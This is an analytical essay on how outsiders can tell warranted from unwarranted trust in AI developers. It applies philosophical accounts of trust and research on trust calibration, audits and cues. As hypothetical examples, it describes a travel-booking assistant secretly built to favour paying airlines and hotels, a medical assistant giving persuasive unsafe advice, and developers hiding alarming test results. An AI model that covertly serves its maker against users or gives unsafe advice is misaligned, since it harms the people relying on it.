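# Distinguishing warranted from unwarranted public trust in AI developers

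## What trust, trustworthiness and warrant mean

Public trust in AI developers is outsiders' trust that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will build and sell artificial intelligence responsibly. An AI developer here means a company that trains the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and similar products. Customers give the company private information and act on the answers its products give. Legislators decide how closely to supervise it, partly based on what it tells them. Even people who have never used its products are affected by its decisions about what to release. Almost none of these people can inspect the models or sit in on those decisions, so they have to judge the company by its statements, its record and reports from independent examiners.

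That judgement is hard, in AI as in other industries, because honest and dishonest companies both want outsiders to trust them. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that untrustworthy people have to mask their untrustworthiness, because a deception that others can easily detect fails. Pollsters can find out how much people trust a company, but it is much harder to find out whether the company deserves that trust.

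### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the party they trust. Carolyn McLeod draws this distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, where she says that trusting involves accepting that the other party could let you down and relying on them to be competent and willing. A trustworthy party is competent and willing to do what others trust it to do, though philosophers disagree about whether it must also be willing for the right reasons. Trust and trustworthiness can change independently. A company could start testing its models more carefully without anyone outside noticing, and an advertising campaign could win it a lot of trust without any change to its tests.

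Competence is easy to overlook because discussions of trust tend to focus on honesty. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, describes an exercise in which one psychotherapy patient falls backwards into the arms of another, who has said "Trust me!" but is too weak to hold her. The catcher was honest but misjudged his own strength. An AI company can likewise sincerely promise to keep a powerful model under control and be wrong about whether it knows how.

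Trust requires more than reliance. To rely on something happening is to act on the assumption that it will, whatever one thinks of the motives behind it. People rely in this way on alarm clocks, shelves and the weather. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 paper that started much of the modern philosophical discussion, held that to trust people is to depend on their good will, which leaves us open to betrayal and not just disappointment. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on any good will towards them. Baier's first approximation to a definition of trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

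An example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, shows how reliance can turn into trust. A colleague habitually brings too much lunch to work, and you eat the leftovers. If there are none one day, you have no complaint. But if the two of you have started eating together, and your colleague has described tomorrow's meal and you have said how much you are looking forward to it, you might reasonably expect an apology when no lunch appears. Hawley attributes the difference between reliance and trust to a commitment, while Baier attributed it to good will.

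Baier wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." She imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Shoppers with no other shop may keep buying there, counting on the new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep him careful. Many dealings with AI companies are plausibly similar. A business may depend on a developer to keep its data secret purely because a leak would bring lawsuits and lost contracts. That is a good reason for as long as the threat lasts, but it gives no assurance about a leak that the developer could conceal, or one that would do it very little harm. A customer who trusts the developer expects it to take care in those cases too.

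Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that only things with wills are fit objects of trust. She counted firms and government bodies among them but not machinery, so on her view it makes sense to speak of betrayal by a corporation. Trust in an AI system is harder to make sense of. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) note that researchers usually apply to software a model of trust between people, based on ability, benevolence and integrity, but that only ability transfers well. Trust in an AI system should therefore be distinguished from trust in its developer. A person might find a chatbot accurate and rely on it every day, yet still think its developer would withhold bad news about safety.

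*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), an excerpt from O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, argues that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that we have no use for it where we have proof. Past some threshold, monitoring seems to replace trust. If you ask someone to drive your car straight home and then follow them the whole way, you are no longer trusting them to do it, though buying extra insurance beforehand seems compatible with trust. Laws and inspections can therefore reduce the trust an AI company asks for, but they can't eliminate it, because the inspectors may themselves be careless or compromised, and O'Neill saw no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

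To distrust someone is to think she will fail at something she ought to do, which is more than not trusting her. If you don't rely on a colleague because she is busy, she has no reason to mind, but if she learns that you distrust her without good grounds, she may well be hurt. It is also possible to suspend judgement, neither trusting nor distrusting. Someone who knows almost nothing about a particular AI company probably belongs in this middle position.

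### Justified trust and well-grounded trust

"Warranted" trust can mean at least two things. In McLeod's terms, trust is *justified* when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third sense, *plausible*, for cases where the basic conditions for trust exist at all. The first two usually occur together, which is why good evidence is worth having, but trust can be one without the other.

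A driver who needs new brake pads goes to a garage that has repaired her car before. She once had an independent mechanic check its work, and he found it sound. She doesn't know that the owner has since fallen into debt and begun charging for parts he never fits. Her trust is justified but not well-grounded. Her neighbour chooses a different garage because its owner has a firm handshake and displays a slogan about honesty. That owner is in fact honest, so the neighbour's trust is well-grounded, but it isn't justified. He gets good brakes by luck, because his way of choosing could just as readily have led him to a dishonest garage.

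An outsider cannot directly check whether trust in an AI company is well-grounded, since that would require already knowing whether the company is trustworthy, but can examine the evidence. From here on, *warranted trust* means trust based on evidence that would have been different if the trusted party had been less trustworthy. The garage's handshake and slogan fail this condition because a dishonest garage can offer both. The independent mechanic's inspection meets it because, if the garage had been cheating at the time, the mechanic would have found worse repairs.

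The definition is close to McLeod's "justified", but it is stricter than some everyday uses of that word. A long, serious-looking safety document does not warrant trust if a careless company would have published much the same one, even if a reader finds it convincing. The word "because" also excludes a driver who has seen the mechanic's inspection but chooses the garage for the handshake, since that driver has good evidence but doesn't use it. Warranted trust can still lead to harm. The inspection could not reveal a later change in the owner, and the driver in the example is harmed by relying on outdated evidence.

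The same condition applies to distrust, which is warranted when it is based on evidence that would have been different if the company were more trustworthy. Someone who distrusts every AI company because of a film about murderous robots may be right about one of them, but their distrust is unwarranted because the film would have been the same however trustworthy that company was.

### The four cases

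People can trust or distrust a company, and the company can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, so there are four combinations. Suppose a hospital manager is deciding whether to buy a model that drafts discharge notes. The manager would be relying on the developer's word that it has tested the model thoroughly and found serious errors to be rare.

If the manager trusts the developer and the developer deserves it, doctors save time and patients get clearer notes. Some risk remains, since competent and honest companies make mistakes too. Well-placed trust can also harm third parties. Baier pointed out in her 1991 lectures that trust is only as good as the enterprise it serves, since the members of a death squad may be entirely trustworthy to one another. A developer could likewise serve its customers faithfully in work that harms everyone else, so the customers' well-placed trust does not show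 that the public should be content.

If the manager trusts a developer that exaggerated its tests, patients go home with wrong instructions. Haritz and colleagues call this overtrust. It leads to preventable harm, which in this example falls on people who took no part in the decision. The developer benefits, at least for a while. In her lecture on auditing, O'Neill gives the example of Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose fraud deceived supposedly shrewd professionals as well as ordinary savers. Overtrust can also go undetected. Baier warned of exploitation that goes unnoticed for long periods because it is bland and friendly, and a pleasant, helpful product is well suited to that.

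Distrusting a developer that deserves trust also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. Doctors who don't use the model keep writing notes late at night, and some of those notes contain mistakes it would have caught. O'Neill's example of misplaced mistrust is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Some British and German parents refused it because they falsely believed it was riskier than the disease, and this put other people's children at risk as well as their own. Undertrust also keeps people from learning things they need to know. When a company truthfully reports a danger in its own models, listeners who dismiss the report as marketing are no better protected than if the company had kept quiet. O'Neill compared conscientious professionals under general suspicion to Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess who told the truth and whom nobody believed, and she feared that such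 suspicion would eventually make them truly cynical. Similarly, if a developer faces the same suspicion whether it discloses problems or hides them, it has one less reason to disclose them.

Distrusting a developer that doesn't deserve trust is right, but it still creates burdens. The manager has to do without the product, find another supplier, or pay staff to check every note. Many people lack even those options. O'Neill observed that nobody can opt out of public goods or public harms, and that when people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of whether they trust. This applies to patients whose hospital has already bought the system and to employees whose firm requires a chatbot. A large number of users is therefore rather weak evidence of trust in the maker. People who have to rely on a party they distrust can still protect themselves, for instance by withholding sensitive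 data or insisting on penalties in the contract.

Philosophers have written far more about misplaced trust than about misplaced distrust, presumably, McLeod suggests, because they think misplaced trust does more harm. For an AI company, which mistake is worse seems to depend on the decision. If a nurse reads each draft note before it goes out, an undeserving developer can do limited damage, and refusing a good product may well be the worse mistake. Misplaced trust looks much worse when the decision is whether to let a company publish a model for anyone to copy, because nobody can later undo that. A person can sensibly act on the company's word in the hospital and demand far more evidence about publication, without having changed their mind about the company.

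### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The sensible aim is to trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust others, which requires first judging whether a party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Discussions of public trust often assume instead that there is too little of it and that somebody should rebuild it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the British Parliament, O'Neill called the wish for more trust "a stupid aim". She argued that trust benefits the people who place it only when they place it well, and otherwise benefits whoever is deceiving them. Madoff's clients, for example, had too much trust, and a campaign to raise their confidence would have made them poorer.

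Other people give trust, so a company can't rebuild it by its own efforts. But a company can be trustworthy, and it can supply evidence that outsiders are able to use. Other people's trust is no substitute for that evidence. O'Neill was criticizing advertisements based on the idea that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. Large numbers of buyers can be wrong, as can the users of a popular chatbot.

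Trust sometimes has value, however, before anyone has earned it. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. O'Neill also quotes the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's remark that a person with no trust at all could not get up in the morning. But therapeutic trust works through the teenager's wish to live up to his parents' opinion of him, and it makes sense only when the family can cope with a damaged car. An AI company may care about its public standing in general, but it is less likely to be moved by any one customer's trust, and some of its possible failures are much more serious than a damaged car. O'Neill's argument is also compatible with everyday trust, because she objects to increasing the total amount of trust without asking who receives it.

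A company that says it wants to build trust may not be trying to deserve it, because trust brings in customers and eases the pressure for regulation either way. Advice on winning trust can even discourage candour. In the *Fortune* article *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) drew on aviation to advise the head of Anthropic that stating a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing. This may be correct as marketing advice, but if the fear is real, people deciding how far to trust the company are better off hearing it.

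Governments have mixed aims as well. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a market in AI assurance, or independent checks on AI systems. In the foreword, the minister describes assurance as a way to demonstrate trustworthiness, which is O'Neill's aim, but also speaks of driving adoption. In the summary, the government lists greater trust alongside economic growth and attracting businesses that want to adopt AI. Favourable findings serve all these aims, but the aims conflict when an assessor finds a serious fault, because trust in that product should then fall. A government that wanted well-placed trust would count the fall as a success for the scheme, while one that mainly wanted adoption would see a setback and might prefer a more lenient assessor.

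## Specifying what an AI developer is trusted to do

A teacher who says she trusts an AI company may mean its chatbot marks essays accurately. A virologist who says he distrusts the same company may mean he doubts it would hold back a model that could help someone make a weapon. The two may not disagree about anything, and readers would learn very little about the company from a poll that counted one yes and one no.

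Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin and lists variants that replace X with a valued thing that A leaves in B's care or a domain in which A depends on B. People rarely trust anyone completely. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) give the example of a patient who trusts his physician with prescriptions but neither trusts nor distrusts her to repair his car, because car repair has nothing to do with her job. Similarly, people can't answer "Do you trust this company?" without knowing what the company would be trusted to do.

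Who trusts the developer also matters. In *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, Alfano and Huijts describe a party's trustworthiness as varying with the people it deals with, the field, and how strongly those people's dependence on it moves it to act. A developer might guard a bank's files closely but be careless with the conversations of its free chatbot's users.

### Five tasks

Talk about trust in AI companies tends to run together at least five tasks.

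| What people trust the developer to do | Who depends on it | How a failure might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a product that works as described | Customers and the people they serve | Users check the output and find errors |
| Report risks honestly | Legislators, customers and the public | Somebody compares published test results with internal ones |
| Take care with data | Users, and anyone whose details they type in | A leak, or a use of the data that nobody agreed to |
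| Keep safety promises when they cost money | Everyone whom the promises protect | The company launches a product although its own conditions for delay apply |
| Hold back dangerous capabilities | People who may never use the product | Somebody misuses a model after its release |

Outsiders have by far the most evidence about the product, since millions of people use it every day. That evidence is a poor guide to how well the developer does its other tasks. A company whose software rarely fails probably has capable engineers, which is weak evidence that it keeps data secure, but it could still conceal an alarming test result. Reporting dangers also takes competence as well as honesty, since a company with poor tests may not find them.

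A company can easily keep a promise to put safety first when doing so requires no sacrifice, so years of keeping it under those conditions are weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Restraint is even harder to judge from outside, because successful restraint consists of things that didn't happen.

The tasks can also conflict. A customer may see a refusal to answer a question about pathogens as a defect, while the public would see it as restraint. A full public account of a dangerous capability might help people who want to use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Jones argues that when two people count on you for incompatible things, you have to be untrustworthy to one of them. No developer can be trustworthy to everybody about everything, so a general verdict on its trustworthiness would depend on an unstated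 choice about whose reliance counts.

### Four accounts of a trustworthy company

Naming the task does not settle what would make a company trustworthy to do it. In particular, philosophers disagree about whether the company's motives matter, and an outsider would look for different evidence under each account. For example, a hypothetical developer might promise to delete customers' conversations after thirty days.

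On Hardin's encapsulated interest account, the developer is trustworthy if it makes its customers' interests part of its own because it wants to keep its relationship with them. It deletes the conversations because it would lose business otherwise. An outsider should look at where the company's money comes from, how easily customers could leave, and whether they would find out about a breach. The account suits dealings between strangers, who often know little about each other's motives beyond self-interest. It reassures non-customers much less, since the company may have no relationship with them that it wants to keep.

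The main objection is that Hardin has described only reliability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn McLeod imagines a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves their interests only as far as he must to make them stay, and they don't know he is violating their interest in not being objectified. Hardin's account seems to count him as trustworthy, but the women would not if they knew why he employed them. The invented developer could similarly delete every conversation on time, but only after extracting a profile of each customer to sell to advertisers.

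A defender of Hardin could reply that people need only reliability from a company. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, offers some support for this, though she was not defending Hardin. She argued that trustworthiness in a person is an admirable trait, one to encourage in one's children, whereas a corporation's trustworthiness may be more like the reliability of a well-made car. She thought we could give up the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability for groups and lose little. The reply works only if people fully describe what they are relying on the company to do. The developer that sells profiles, for example, reliably deletes conversations but does not reliably protect privacy.

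If Baier is right that trust depends on goodwill, a trustworthy developer would delete the conversations because it cared about the people who had them. The best evidence would be care that brought no reward, such as repairing a privacy fault that no customer had noticed and telling customers about it. Friendly public statements are much weaker evidence. Alfano and Huijts say that people in small groups build trust partly by laughing and suffering together, which a company can't do with everyone it affects. They think an ambassador who gives the company a human face is usually more marketing than a reliable signal.

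Critics object that goodwill isn't necessary for trust, since we trust strangers without assuming they feel any toward us. Goodwill is also hard to attribute to a company. According to Hawley, Baier accepted that her account could not easily cover organisations. One reply is to define goodwill to include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling, so that a company could show it through careful procedures. Jones once defended this broader definition but gave it up because she worried that "goodwill" would then mean little more than having some positive motive. Under the broader definition, an outsider can still check whether anyone inside the company has the job of protecting customers' interests and the power to stop a profitable plan.

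Katherine Hawley's account of trust between individuals leaves out motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, and to be trustworthy is to act in line with one's commitments, for whatever reason. A developer that keeps a commitment to delete conversations meets this standard whether it acts out of legal caution or kindness. To apply the account, an outsider would list the company's commitments, including those beyond its published promises, and then compare its conduct with them. According to a University of St Andrews summary of Hawley's work, you could rightly feel betrayed by a best friend who failed to support you in a hard time, even if the friend had never promised to. Similarly, a company that sells a medical model to hospitals has plausibly taken on a commitment to warn them of serious faults, whatever its contract says.

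If only explicit commitments counted, a company could protect its reputation for trustworthiness by promising almost nothing. But companies and their critics are most likely to dispute the implicit ones. Andrew Kirton raises a different objection to Hawley's account, using the case of an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had committed to saving officers first. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that commitment and felt betrayed when they kept it. The public might similarly trust a developer to break a delivery contract if it discovered that the model was dangerous. Hawley's defenders could answer that the rescuers also had a weightier, unspoken commitment to save whoever was in most danger. That seems right, but it means an outsider has to rank a company's commitments as well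 as list them.

An outsider applying O'Neill's test of competence, honesty and reliability to the invented developer would ask whether its engineers can erase data from every backup, whether its past statements about data were true, and whether it has deleted data on schedule year after year. Somebody could check all three without knowing anyone's motives. O'Neill is among the critics who deny that trust requires goodwill.

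One objection is that a company could pass this test for as long as honesty happened to be profitable, which Baier would call grounds for reliance, not trust. The best reply is probably to define the task so that it includes cases where honesty is unprofitable. People can ask whether the developer would delete the data even if a buyer offered a fortune for it. A developer that would is reliable in the sense they need, whatever its motive. This answers the objection, but a record from years when honesty was profitable can't settle what the developer would do when it wasn't. Asking about incentives, as Hardin does, helps predict when a good record is likely to end, even for someone who rejects his definition of trust.

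### Whether a company can be more than reliable

Hawley doubts that groups can be trustworthy, which calls into question whether it makes sense to trust an AI developer at all. If a company can be reliable or unreliable but never trustworthy, outsiders should study its incentives and the individuals who run it instead of asking whether the company itself deserves trust.

Bennett (2023) sets out and answers two of Hawley's reasons in *Trusting groups*. Hawley held that an organisation's statements are produced by internal mechanisms rather than freely chosen, so nobody stands behind them as a person stands behind a promise. She also held that anger at an organisation is often really anger at its members or at wider social structures. Bennett partly sympathises with the second point. Many people were furious with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, but the company's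 negligence may have come from incompetence, internal dysfunction or cost-cutting, none of which is a personal slight against those it harmed.

Bennett rejects the claim about words, using the example of a resident who has heard that a local factory is polluting the water. The resident could accept the company's public statements, read the evidence it submitted to the regulator, or test the waste water herself. The company could choose to mislead her in its statements, so believing them leaves her vulnerable in a way that testing the water does not. Someone worried about an AI model can likewise accept the developer's statement that the model is safe, study the test results the developer has published, or run their own tests.

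This seems a good answer for honest reporting. Few outsiders can repeat a developer's internal tests, so at some point they have to take its word, and whether the company deserves to be believed is then a real question. Bennett proposes that trusting a group means relying on it because we judge its commitments, and its capacity to act on them, favourably. The capacity matters because even a chief executive's sincere promise is unreliable if the sales department can overrule the safety team. Clark (2024) likewise argues that organisations can have the capacities needed to respond to other people's reliance on them.

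### Whether people can trust an AI system

Whether anyone can trust the software is more controversial. Many philosophers regard the phrase "trustworthy AI" as a category error. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lays out their argument that a thing is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and that AI systems have none of these. On this view, AI systems can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because neither word applies to them.

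Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that worked on the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *The problem with trust* (Krüger and Wilson, 2022) quotes his warning that an untrustworthy corporation with good, robust AI would be more effective at behaving unethically. On this view, calling the AI trustworthy draws attention away from doubts about the corporation's trustworthiness.

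The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a related worry, according to Durán and Pozzi's survey of the dispute. If people treat AI systems as things to trust, companies may try to escape blame for a harmful product by pointing to its autonomy. Durán and Pozzi also describe four ways of defending trust in AI and find a difficulty in each.

Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a weak form of agency to AI systems. They compare these systems to the Berlin key, which plays an active part in keeping a building secure because its owner can't take it out of the lock without locking the door. But agency this weak probably couldn't make a system responsible for letting anyone down. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues propose that a physician trusts a diagnostic system once she has found it accurate and stops monitoring it. But people rely on many things without monitoring them, so this may be ordinary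 reliance rather than trust.

The other two defences involve the people who make the system. On Philip Nickel's account, the physician gives the system discretion over part of a medical decision and expects it to work as it should, while its designers are morally obliged to make sure that it does. Durán and Pozzi find it unclear whether the physician is trusting the system or the designers. Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. But a system that learns may do things its engineers could not have foreseen, so a patient could suffer from a wrong diagnosis even though nobody had been careless.

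Durán and Pozzi leave the dispute unresolved. Zanotti and colleagues try to avoid it by treating trust in AI as a separate notion that shares a core with trust between people. In both cases, someone is vulnerable and needs more than reliability from the other party. For AI, the extra element includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They cite skin-cancer detectors, some of which matched or beat doctors in tests while others did much worse on dark skin. A patient with dark skin could not tell from a good average score how well a detector would work for her.

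Sutrop's position is the most useful for judging a developer, and the objection to it is weaker than it first appears. Although nobody can reasonably trust engineers to foresee everything a model will do, people can trust them to search for surprises before release, admit how much they don't know, and act quickly when something goes wrong. A company can do these things well or badly even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

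### Two targets, two conditions and the case for assurance

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) address the questions about the system and the company together. All six authors worked at Google, which sells AI assistants and so has an interest in how people judge them. The paper makes a philosophical argument and reports no experiment, so readers can assess its reasoning without having to trust any reported results.

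They say that users may trust two targets, the assistant and its developer, and that each must meet two conditions. It must be competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned, meaning in keeping with the user's values and interests. Trust can therefore go wrong in four ways:

- **The assistant lacks competence.** Someone with no financial expertise lets an overhyped assistant manage her money and can't recognise its mistakes.
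- **The developer lacks competence.** Users assume that the company knows how to show that its product is safe, and it doesn't. The authors think researchers often neglect this case.
- **The assistant lacks alignment.** A medical assistant trained on a forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses gives persuasive but unsafe advice, although its developer never intended this.
- **The developer lacks alignment.** A user believes her assistant books holidays to suit her tastes, but the company has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access.

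The travel assistant works exactly as its maker intended. The user could test it for years, find every booking correct, and never learn that she was paying too much. Evidence about a product's quality would not reveal that its developer was serving someone else's interests.

Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels. At the level of design, developers should test how an assistant affects its users as well as what it can do, since a humanlike manner can lead people to trust it more than its abilities justify. Evidence about design is not enough, partly because companies can't anticipate every use and partly because assistants gather intimate information that users need the company to protect. So they also want evidence about organisational practices, such as internal review bodies, testing teams independent of the people who build the product, and claims precise enough for others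 to prove false.

They don't think a company's own practices are enough either. Commercial goals put pressure on internal safeguards, companies may have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, and the field has few settled standards. They also cite the observation that signing a voluntary commitment can improve a company's reputation at once, while breaking it often has few consequences. Their third level is therefore governance by outsiders, including regulators, standards bodies and auditors. Even there, responsibility can be hard to assign when one company trains a model and another builds the assistant.

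Manzini and colleagues base these proposals on a distinction between trust and *confidence*, which they call "assured reliance". Trust depends on beliefs about the other party's motives or commitments, whereas confidence depends on beliefs about the system around them. For example, a patient at an unfamiliar hospital who knows nothing about her doctor's motives can still be confident of decent treatment, because she knows that laws, professional norms and certification constrain what doctors do. Manzini and colleagues hold that assurances and guarantees should reduce the need for trust when people can't form sound beliefs about motives, and especially when the other party may legitimately have competing interests.

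This is sensible advice for dealing with AI developers, whose interests often differ from those of their users and whose motives outsiders can hardly see. It is harder to follow than the hospital example suggests, because medicine has had much longer to develop its rules and AI has fewer rules to be confident in. Assurance, including audits, is also incomplete. The paper accepts that AI systems are too complex for certainty and that documents about safeguards can signal trustworthiness but not prove it.

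The framework also has a gap concerning the public. It defines alignment by the values and interests of users, but restraint with dangerous capabilities sometimes means refusing what a user wants, to protect people who have never used the product. The paper acknowledges that some users' interests may harm others, and leaves open whose values an assistant should follow. For this task, an outsider would have to ask whether the developer's interests fit those of the people at risk. Hardin's account gives a reason to worry, since those people aren't customers and can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription.

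Assurance works best for tasks that somebody can define in advance and check afterwards. An inspector can find out whether a company deleted data on schedule, and a law can turn a promise to delay a risky launch into a duty. Assurance works less well when the developer must use judgement, for example to decide whether an unexpected capability is too dangerous to release. Outsiders must then either trust the company to decide well or give the decision to someone else.

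## Testing whether trust tracks trustworthiness

A poll may find that most people trust an AI company to keep their conversations private, but it can't show whether they would trust the company less if it were careless with those conversations. The poll result would be the same whether people had read about the company's security or just liked its advertisements.

### The causal test

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to tell warranted trust from unwarranted trust. The paper is about trust in AI models, so its test needs some changes before it fits a company.

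The first step in the test is to name the *contract*, which is what the person expects the model to do. A contract can be explicit, such as a stated level of accuracy, or implicit, such as an expectation that the model won't discriminate by race. The idea comes partly from Hawley's commitment account of trust. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

The contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do, has to be specified carefully. In one of their examples, a credit-scoring model is right only half the time, so trusting it to be correct seems unwarranted. But an explanation of how it works might reveal that it is usually right about some groups of applicants and usually wrong about others. A loan officer would then know when to believe it, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

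A person's trust in a model is warranted if it would change when the model's ability to keep the contract changed. Otherwise it is unwarranted, however strong it is. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust a model, then making the model worse or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the amount of change indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

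Trust can also change too much. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 papers, quotes a warning from one of them that people whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting. For example, someone who abandons a good model after a slight decline has overreacted to a real change.

### Being right by luck

Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. The user may well be right that the model is accurate, since developers with large budgets can often afford both good interfaces and accurate models. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if somebody made the predictions worse and left the interface alone.

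*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) calls trust "appropriate" when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, whether or not the trust is warranted.

*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues that bad reasons for trust matter even when the result is good, because someone who trusts a good physician for a bad reason is likely to trust bad physicians too. This seems right for AI companies, which change over time and which people have to judge repeatedly, but the argument is weaker for someone who will only ever make one choice. Another reason is specific to companies. Once they learn that people judge a model by its interface, a company with a poor model can spend its money on the interface, which makes the interface a worse guide to the model.

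The same article sorts trust and distrust into eight cases, according to whether the other party is trustworthy and whether the person has good reasons. Only two are well placed: having good reasons to trust a trustworthy party or to distrust an untrustworthy one. In some of the other six, the person has noticed something relevant but concluded too much from it. For example, one patient trusts a charlatan because a single recommendation happened to match medical guidelines, and another stops trusting a well-tested system because a single recommendation departed from them. People who judge an AI company by one candid admission or one broken promise risk making the same mistake.

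### From evidence to judgement

According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust in a model can have two kinds of cause. The cause is *intrinsic* when people understand how the model reaches its decisions and that process matches their idea of good reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, but must know that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. People who have no idea what good reasoning looks like for a task can't gain this kind of trust, even in a very simple model.

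Trust has an *extrinsic* cause when it comes from the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues regard this as trust in an evaluation, and a model can pass a good evaluation only if it is able to keep the contract. Evidence from everyday use is realistic, but nobody controls which cases come up. Testers can choose questions to examine a particular contract, such as whether a model performs equally well for people of different races, but their questions may not resemble real cases.

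For a company, intrinsic evidence would concern how it makes decisions, such as whether its safety staff can stop a launch, and extrinsic evidence would be its track record. Outsiders can misjudge both. Managers may not follow the company's published procedures, and a track record is a good test only if it includes situations like the ones people are worried about.

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) use their Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain how people form these judgements. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from *cues*, much as they might infer that someone is extraverted from colourful clothes and a lot of talking. Cues about an AI system include its test scores, the look of its interface, a certificate and the maker's logo.

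A useful cue has to be relevant, meaning that it varies with actual trustworthiness. A system's performance on the task is usually relevant. Brand popularity is less relevant, and a humanlike manner may be completely irrelevant, since designers can give one to any system. The people judging trustworthiness also need to have access to the cue, notice it, and give it the right weight.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives useful help with making a poison. This result is highly relevant to whether the company can be trusted to release the model safely, but outsiders can't use it if the company keeps it secret. If the company instead reports it deep inside the system card, the document developers publish to describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, few people will notice it. A journalist who does find it may still misread it, perhaps by comparing it with a score from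 an easier test.

Many cues come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, such as certificates and recommendations from coworkers. They save a lot of time, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. A manager may praise a system because it cuts costs, and an employee who hears this may assume that the system is accurate. Anyone who uses a secondary cue therefore also has to judge its source.

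People can use every available cue sensibly and still be wrong because a relevant one was missing, like the driver who didn't know that her garage had started to cheat. Schlicker and colleagues caution against blaming people for such mistakes and recommend making the missing cue available instead. They also suggest putting an expiry date on some cues, such as performance figures, since cues can lose relevance when circumstances change.

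The model is theoretical, and Schlicker and colleagues report no experiment of their own to support it. They adapted it from older psychological research on how people judge each other's personalities, so extending it to companies is fairly reasonable. However, companies complicate the model because they can find out which cues people look for and then produce them.

### Applying the test to a company

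Jacovi and colleagues say their definition of warranted trust does not cover trust in a developer. They treat that as trust between people, where ability and good intentions don't guarantee success. Someone fully able and willing to keep a promise may catch a cold and fail to keep it. They think it is hard to say whether such a person was trustworthy, whereas a model has well-defined capabilities and no real intentions.

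This is a good reason not to judge anyone by a single outcome. But it doesn't seem to rule out a causal test for companies, because we can think of trustworthiness as making a company very likely to keep its commitments, even if it occasionally fails. The practical difficulty is greater, because nobody can make a company like Anthropic dishonest to see whether the public notices. Outsiders have to look for differences in trustworthiness that already exist.

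If one developer reports its test results more fully than another, people who know both should trust it more to report risks. But even if they do, they may be right only by luck, because a rich developer can pay for both thorough tests and a good advertising campaign, and their trust may come from the advertising. A better test would compare companies that are about equally famous and well liked but differ in how well they keep the commitment to report risks. Suitable pairs may be hard to find because there are only a handful of leading developers.

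Outsiders can also watch how people react to revelations. If a newspaper reports that a company hid a data leak, its readers should trust the company less with their data. If they don't, their trust probably never depended on how careful the company was. A fall in trust is a better sign, because it shows that people respond to evidence, but it also means they had trusted a careless company until the report gave them that evidence.

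It also matters where trust falls. If people lose just as much trust in a rival that had nothing to do with the leak, or start to doubt the company's ability to write good software, they are probably reacting to the scandal in general. A wider loss of trust makes more sense if the newspaper has uncovered a practice common throughout the industry.

Some events should not affect how much people trust a company. A new logo or a charming interview with the chief executive has very little bearing on whether the company deletes data on schedule. If people trust it more with their data afterwards, at least that increase is unwarranted.

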